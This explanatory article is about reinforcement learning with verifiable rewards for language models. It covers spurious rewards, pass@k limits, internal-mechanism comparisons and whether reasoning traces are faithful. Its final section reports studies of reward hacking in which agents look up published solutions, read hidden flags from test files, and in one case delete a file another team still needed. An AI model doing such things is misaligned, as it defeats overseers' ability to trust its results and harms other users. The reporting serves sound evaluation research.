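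Part of the gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse when Wu and colleagues put each question inside the official chat template, a fixed text that the base model had not been trained to handle. Much of its apparent gain from RLVR only brought it up to the score it could already reach without the template. Shao and colleagues had noticed that even meaningless placeholder text could raise the score. Their follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without any training, nearly as much as the random reward did.

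These explanations are compatible, because clipping can strengthen whatever the model already tends to write, which on MATH-500 included Python code and memorized solutions. How much each contributed is still unsettled. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with a spurious reward as a control, which would give RLVR a baseline, as an untrained encoder does for a probe. On MATH-500, the correct reward raised the score by 29.1 points, which was 7.7 points more than the random reward did.

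### New abilities or more reliable ones

Random rewards can only draw out what a model can already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, argues that the same largely applies to correct rewards. The evidence comes from pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

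$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and training makes a model much better at the first but unable to solve the second.

| Model | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.997 |
| After training | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores almost three times as high as the untrained model, but with seven or more attempts, the untrained model has the higher average.

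Yue and colleagues compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions across several model families, sizes and training algorithms. They found that the base models could already produce all the reasoning paths of the trained ones. Training made good paths more frequent, but the trained models could no longer solve some problems that the base models could solve given enough attempts.

The improvement is still useful, because someone who wants an answer can't use one correct solution among 256 without a way to recognize it. A high pass@256 can also reflect lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 percent of the time. Researchers therefore need to read the solutions before crediting a base model with an ability.

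*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a training method that improved both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. The method uses pass@k to find problems near or beyond the limit of what the model can solve. A teacher then guides the model on those problems, and reinforcement learning consolidates what it has learned. Because the new reasoning patterns came from the teacher, the result does not show that a model can discover them from reward alone.

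Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment is a better test of that, because the model had no teacher. After training with the correct reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B earned a higher reward than the untrained model's best in 16 attempts. However, beating the best of 16 attempts is much easier than beating the best of 256, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did not beat even its best of 16.

Shao and colleagues limit their version of the claim to the amounts of computation that open-source projects use for this kind of training. Most of the detailed experiments here used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, so they are weak evidence about what reinforcement learning does in the largest commercial models.

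### Comparing networks before and after training

A score can rise because the features contain new information or because the policy makes better use of information they already contained. Researchers have begun to compare a model's internal workings before and after reinforcement learning to distinguish these two causes.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) studies attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and reports that new ones emerge during post-training. A new head may compute something the model could not compute before, or it may give later layers access to something other parts already computed. The paper cites recent evidence that RLVR adds little new knowledge and mostly activates or rearranges abilities the model already had.

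*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies two groups of layers, called the Functional Anchor and the Structural Adapters, in models trained with spurious rewards, and argues that they cause a switch from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. For these tests, the researchers counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This criterion is doubtful because a model can also start getting a question right when it begins to write code or adapts to the prompt. Selecting questions that the model can complete from partial text, as Wu and colleagues did, would be safer.

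Both papers support the claim that this training changes which internal parts matter. But a part can become more important without its features gaining any mathematical information, so whether they gained any is a separate question. A first step would be to probe for the same quantity in the model before and after training. Copying activations from one version to the other would then test whether the policy uses any difference the probe finds, just as edits to Sokoban agents tested whether those agents used their plans.

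Comparing the models' text is easier. Wu and colleagues measured how much each trained model's solutions overlapped with its earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap on MATH-500 was 0.601 after random rewards and 0.555 after correct ones, and on 10-step arithmetic it was 0.251 and 0.193. Correct rewards changed the solutions more in both cases, which fits the idea that they can lead a model to new ways of solving problems. However, the wording of solutions can change without a change in the model's features.

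The written reasoning may also have little to do with the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tracks how much the reasoning affects the model's final answer during RLVR, and whether the reasoning is enough to establish that answer. Both measures can fall even as accuracy improves. On the hardest MATH problems, however, the reasoning's effect on the answer rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and its sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56. The paper suggests that reasoning is more likely to improve when a task can't be learned without it.

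### High scores from cheating

A model can also get the right answer without doing the task. This is called reward hacking, and it differs from goal misgeneralization in that the agent exploits a flaw in the scoring itself. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured how much reward hacking inflates scores on 23 cybersecurity tasks, in which an agent has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Kouremetis tested 22 models with three versions of the instructions and audited all 1,518 runs individually.

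With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the flag from the test system's files. A ban that listed forbidden behaviours and warned of automatic failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the stricter instructions. The total number of runs equals one per model, task and set of instructions, so the figures for individual models are rough.

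Agents also cheat outside cybersecurity. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's rates with others that the Chinese news site East Money reported in *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
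|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With differences this large, two models could reach the same score on a task benchmark in quite different ways. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a file that another team was still using. A program that checked only the free space would have counted this as a success. Faisal also gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, so the order of the leading models is uncertain, but the gap between them and the models at the bottom is far too large to be chance.
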